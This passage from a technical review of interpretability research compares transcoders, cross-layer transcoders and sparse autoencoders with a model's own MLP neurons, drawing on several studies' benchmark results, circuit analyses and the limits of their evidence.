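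All of this work used small models and studied only a few circuits by hand. More recent transcoders are larger. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* uses publicly released transcoders for the Qwen-3 models, each with 163,840 features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also uses a separate transcoder for each layer to find circuits.

Approximation error is a more persistent problem because small errors in each layer can add up. The citation feature's activation was about 12 in the original model but only about 5 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers.

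### Cross-layer transcoders

In 2025 Anthropic researchers extended the method to larger models with a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, as before, but helps to predict the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

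Here ŷ^ℓ is the predicted output of MLP layer ℓ, and a^ℓ′ contains the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′. In key-value terms, a feature has one key and a separate value for each layer it writes to. Training minimizes the sum of all layers' reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty.

The extra values help because models often strengthen the same feature over several layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. In two graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with separate transcoders.

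The team used these features to draw "attribution graphs", in which each link is a feature's activation times a weight, much as in Dunefsky's formula. They also replaced all of a model's MLP layers at once, a much harder test than replacing one. In an 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features gave the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model had predicted wrongly or with high confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the remaining error back in so the outputs match exactly. But they cannot interpret these error terms, and the replacement may still use different mechanisms from the original model to produce the same outputs.

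*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied a version with 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then an Anthropic production model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph included a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate Texas step because the researchers intervened on the original model. But the example was a selected success; the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

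Attention remains a major gap. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct, because that step depended on which tokens the attention layers attended to.

The fixed links between features also became harder to use at this scale. With millions of features sharing the residual stream, two features that are never active together can have a large dot product. Many of the strongest links to a feature for naming games came from apparently unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues got more sensible results by also accounting for how often features were active together, but measuring this requires data, and part of the appeal of the fixed links was that they need none.

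A short path in an attribution graph is weak evidence that the original model takes a short path, unless interventions support it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a test on a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour with direct links that skipped the intermediate steps, and common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

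### A test with known keys and values

It is hard to tell whether a transcoder has found the right keys when nobody knows what they are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a language model whose MLP layers are sparse from the start. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token position, so the layer's output is a sum of at most eight known values.

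To test whether the neurons were interpretable, the team had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 of them and use each description to pick out text that activated the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same next-token loss and 50% for guessing. This is a partial success for training superposition away, an approach Bricken's team had abandoned. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one to reach that loss, and the simple stories may have made the task easier.

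The researchers then trained a smaller layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. It had only 1,024 neurons, any number of which could be active. A typical neuron in the smaller layer became associated with about 150 of the sparse neurons. One was associated with sparse neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", and expressions of time after "upon". This supports the assumption behind transcoders that a polysemantic layer can be a compressed version of a wider, sparser one. It does not show that ordinary layers arise this way, because the smaller layer was trained to copy a sparse one.

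For the main comparison, the team trained an SAE and a transcoder to reproduce the output of the same sparse layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.010, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. The team also found the closest learned vector to each of the layer's true values. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with other ways of enforcing sparsity.

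This is good evidence that learning to imitate the layer recovers its units better than learning to rebuild its output. The test favoured the transcoder, which had almost the same form as the layer and could in principle have reproduced it exactly. Even so, a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a transcoder can predict a layer's output almost perfectly while its values still differ considerably from the true ones. In ordinary models the true units aren't known, but transcoder features can be compared with neurons instead. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons.

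## Do learned features describe the layer better than its own neurons?

Until recently most researchers thought that learned features described the layer better than its neurons did, and automated scores supported this view. These scores, which OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL, measure how well a written description of a unit predicts its activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found that learned features score higher than neurons. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found that transcoder features score higher than SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who cite both results, see such scores as the main reason researchers replaced neurons with learned features. But a high score shows only that a unit is easy to describe, and the layer may not use that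 unit in its computation.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

Ye and colleagues gave neurons, SAE features and transcoder features the same tests, using a benchmark designed for SAEs. They scored the ordinary MLP layer and also a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons at each token. These are the automated interpretability scores for the middle layer of two models, where 1 is perfect:

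| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Neurons, top ten only | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | not tested |
| Neurons of a random network | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Neurons in a version of Gemma-2-2B with random weights score 0.68 even though that network has learned nothing, so most of the score must come from something other than learned meaning. For example, random weights still make a neuron respond more to some words than to others, which may be enough for a usable description. The SAE scores 0.10 above this baseline and ordinary neurons only 0.03, so the SAE's lead looks much larger when measured from the baseline.

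Keeping only the top ten neurons raises their score for ease of description nearly to that of SAE features. The same cut might also have raised the random network's score, but it was not applied there. The ten neurons account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE.

The SAE's score should be compared with the score of an SAE trained on a random network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

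SAEs did clearly better than neurons on one other test, which measures whether changing a few units can separate two properties that often occur together, such as gender and profession. In Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE scored 0.22, while neurons scored 0.05, the same as a random network. However, Ye and colleagues found these scores highly unstable.

One of the authors also looked at the ten strongest examples for 50 random units of each kind, without knowing which kind they were, and found a clear pattern in 14 of the ordinary neurons, 18 of the top-ten neurons, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. The SAE features were therefore no easier to interpret than neurons, but the transcoder's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of that lead came from simple patterns, such as a particular word. Between 8 and 11 units of each kind responded to a broader concept.

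Only one annotator produced these numbers, so we can't tell how much they depend on that person's standards. They may depend on them a great deal, since the rater in Dunefsky and colleagues' study found a much larger share of transcoder features interpretable, though in a different model.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They kept a small set of units working, fixed the others at their average activation, and measured the gap between the scores of the two verbs. Faithfulness is the share of the original gap that remains, after subtracting from both gaps whatever is left when every unit is fixed. They also tried fixing only the chosen units,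 which should remove the model's preference.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, or about one in 2,300, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller for the same faithfulness.

Neurons had looked far worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as neurons. These coordinates mix contributions from many hidden units and are not a privileged basis. When Arora's team used the hidden units' activations instead, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100.

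The rest of the improvement came from a better way of choosing neurons. Testing each neuron would take too long, so researchers estimate a neuron's importance from gradients, which give the effect of a very small change in its activation. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence to its value on the original and averages the gradients along the way. This takes several passes through the model and can give noisy results. The team instead used RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the calculation, such as the attention pattern, at their values for the current sentence. A single pass then gives an estimate for every neuron. The team used RelP only to select neurons, then tested the selected neurons on the original model.

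They also repeated Anthropic's Dallas example in a chat version of the same model. They traced the answer "Austin" to 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose labels seemed especially meaningful. These fell into groups much like those in Anthropic's graph, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote capitals. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is strong evidence that individual neurons can matter, though the team admits that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

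None of this shows that the neurons are monosemantic. One of the neurons that promote "Austin" has the label 'words ending in "un"', and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. A neuron can be decisive in one task and still respond to unrelated things elsewhere. In the earlier two-neuron example, neuron 1 computed A + C. On prompts where C never occurs, it detects A perfectly, and switching it off removes exactly A's contribution.

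A toy model from Elhage and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. It stored 20 features in ten dimensions. The features came in two groups of ten, and those in the same group always occurred together. The model placed the features within each group almost at right angles and let the two groups overlap. Text that involves only one group would therefore show almost no superposition, and sentences that test subject–verb agreement may be like this. The comparison is inexact because the toy model had no activation function on its hidden units. The model explains why the features in one task might not interfere with each other, but not why they would line up with single neurons.

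A description that works for one kind of text is still useful, but Elhage and colleagues wanted to list all of a model's features. They hoped such a list would help researchers show that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Researchers cannot show this from a circuit for one task, because its neurons may have other roles that appear only in other text.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

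Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders on general text. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models have gated MLP layers, like SwiGLU, in which a neuron with input vectors g and u has the activation

$$a = \sigma(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The function σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Strong activations usually occur when g · x is well above zero, where σ barely changes its input. There, a is approximately (g · x)(u · x), so its sign depends on u · x. The input that most strongly activates the neuron points roughly along g + u when the activation is positive and along g − u when it is negative. If g and u are about equally long, these two directions are roughly perpendicular, so they can represent quite different patterns.

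A positive activation adds the neuron's value vector v to the output, and a negative one subtracts it. A gated neuron is therefore like two key-value pairs, one with key g + u and value v, and one with key g − u and value −v. A neuron that responds positively to one topic and negatively to another will look polysemantic if both topics are put in the same list, so the researchers count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

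They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder vector closely matches one of these keys and its decoder vector closely matches the corresponding value, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. At the 0.6 threshold, neuron features accounted for between 38% and 83% of all feature activations two-thirds of the way through the models. At the 0.7 threshold, averaged over the second half of each model, they accounted for between 14% and 59%, and for more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

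Ye and colleagues had found far fewer matches in 2025. Only 3.2% of the transcoder features they examined matched a neuron, and 66% did not resemble any. But they required a cosine above 0.9 between decoder and value vectors, and looked only at layer 13 of a 26-layer model, whereas neuron features become common from about the middle onwards. They also counted features instead of activations. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are 7% of one transcoder's features but account for 53% of its activations. The two studies are compatible because most transcoder features match no neuron, but the ones that do are active far more often.

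Some neuron features affect what the model does. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features matching those neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Are the other features real?

A feature that reflects something in the original layer should reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using transcoders that keep only the 64 most active features at each token. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, and just under half of these were neuron features. In similar transcoders, the encoder vectors of the other features often stayed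 close to their random starting points, so training may have done little to shape them.

The results were quite different for a transcoder whose features each have their own activation threshold. Out of 262,000 features, 67,000 reappeared in a second run, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 stable features therefore matched no neuron, which the researchers do not explain. This undermines their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer, especially since most of the public transcoders they examined use thresholds.

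They also compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, and Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between two Jacobians. In layer 22, alignment with the original layer was about 0.3 for the neuron features, the same as for the whole transcoder, but only about 0.05 for the other features. The researchers take this as evidence that the other features help reproduce the layer's output but not how the layer computes it.

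However, this measure favours neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. Suppose a transcoder has perfectly separated A, B and C in the two-neuron example, and only C is present. Both neurons are on, so the layer's Jacobian includes responses to A and B. The transcoder's Jacobian omits them because its features for A and B are off. The alignment is only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, even though the outputs match exactly. If each neuron combined C with 99 other features instead of one, the alignment would be 0.1. We would expect low alignment from an invented feature, but heavy superposition could also produce it.

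### Strong activations and missing outputs

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how easy neurons and transcoder features are to interpret by showing a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asking which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. This fits the toy-model prediction that weaker activations are more mixed. Neuron features fire only about a third as often as the neurons they match. They seem to work like neurons with a higher threshold, which could make them cleaner keys than the neurons themselves.

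Weak activations may matter little to the model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of many small MLP layers. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these layers raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers found that most neurons have a single dominant role, but some really are polysemantic.

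In ordinary MLP layers, dropping the weaker neurons works badly. When Shabalin and Piotrowski did this in Gemma 3 4B, the squared error in the layers' outputs was larger than if they had always predicted the average output. After they trained a linear correction for each layer, the model's next-token predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, but the error in the layers' outputs was still higher. They infer that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but has no effect on the model's behaviour.

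That may be right, but the comparison was uneven. The correction's training objective included KL divergence itself, while the transcoders were public ones that had no such extra training. The correction also changes what the neurons write. If W is the correction matrix, then

$$W \sum_i a_i v_i = \sum_i a_i\,(W v_i)$$

so every neuron keeps its key but gets a new value. The result is better evidence for the neurons' keys than for their original values.

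### What learned features can add

The clearest evidence for learned features comes from pairs of words such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished the pair from either word without the other, then checked whether the text that activated each most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of the features and none of the neurons. Eight neurons together could still detect the pairs very well, so the information was spread across neurons, as superposition would predict.

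How often transcoders find such features depends heavily on how researchers train them. In Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7% for one transcoder and 2.6% for another. The researchers are unsure whether the original model treats word pairs as units. Word pairs are common enough that a transcoder might learn features for them even if the model does not.

In another example, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activated, and the model had no neuron just for red. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that responded only to red. Transcoders should do this if superposition is the problem, but the example covers only one prompt.

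Learned features probably add the most in early layers. Neuron features made up at most a third of the early-layer features in the attribution graphs, and a smaller share when the researchers kept only the most influential features. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' evidence that early layers use combinations of neurons to detect phrases.

Even so, Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionary learning can fully resolve superposition within a layer, which a complete list of features would require. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models into interpretable components to research that could help AI safety within about 18 months. The team did much to promote the idea of listing every feature but now gives it lower priority, mostly for practical reasons such as the need to investigate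 misaligned behaviour.
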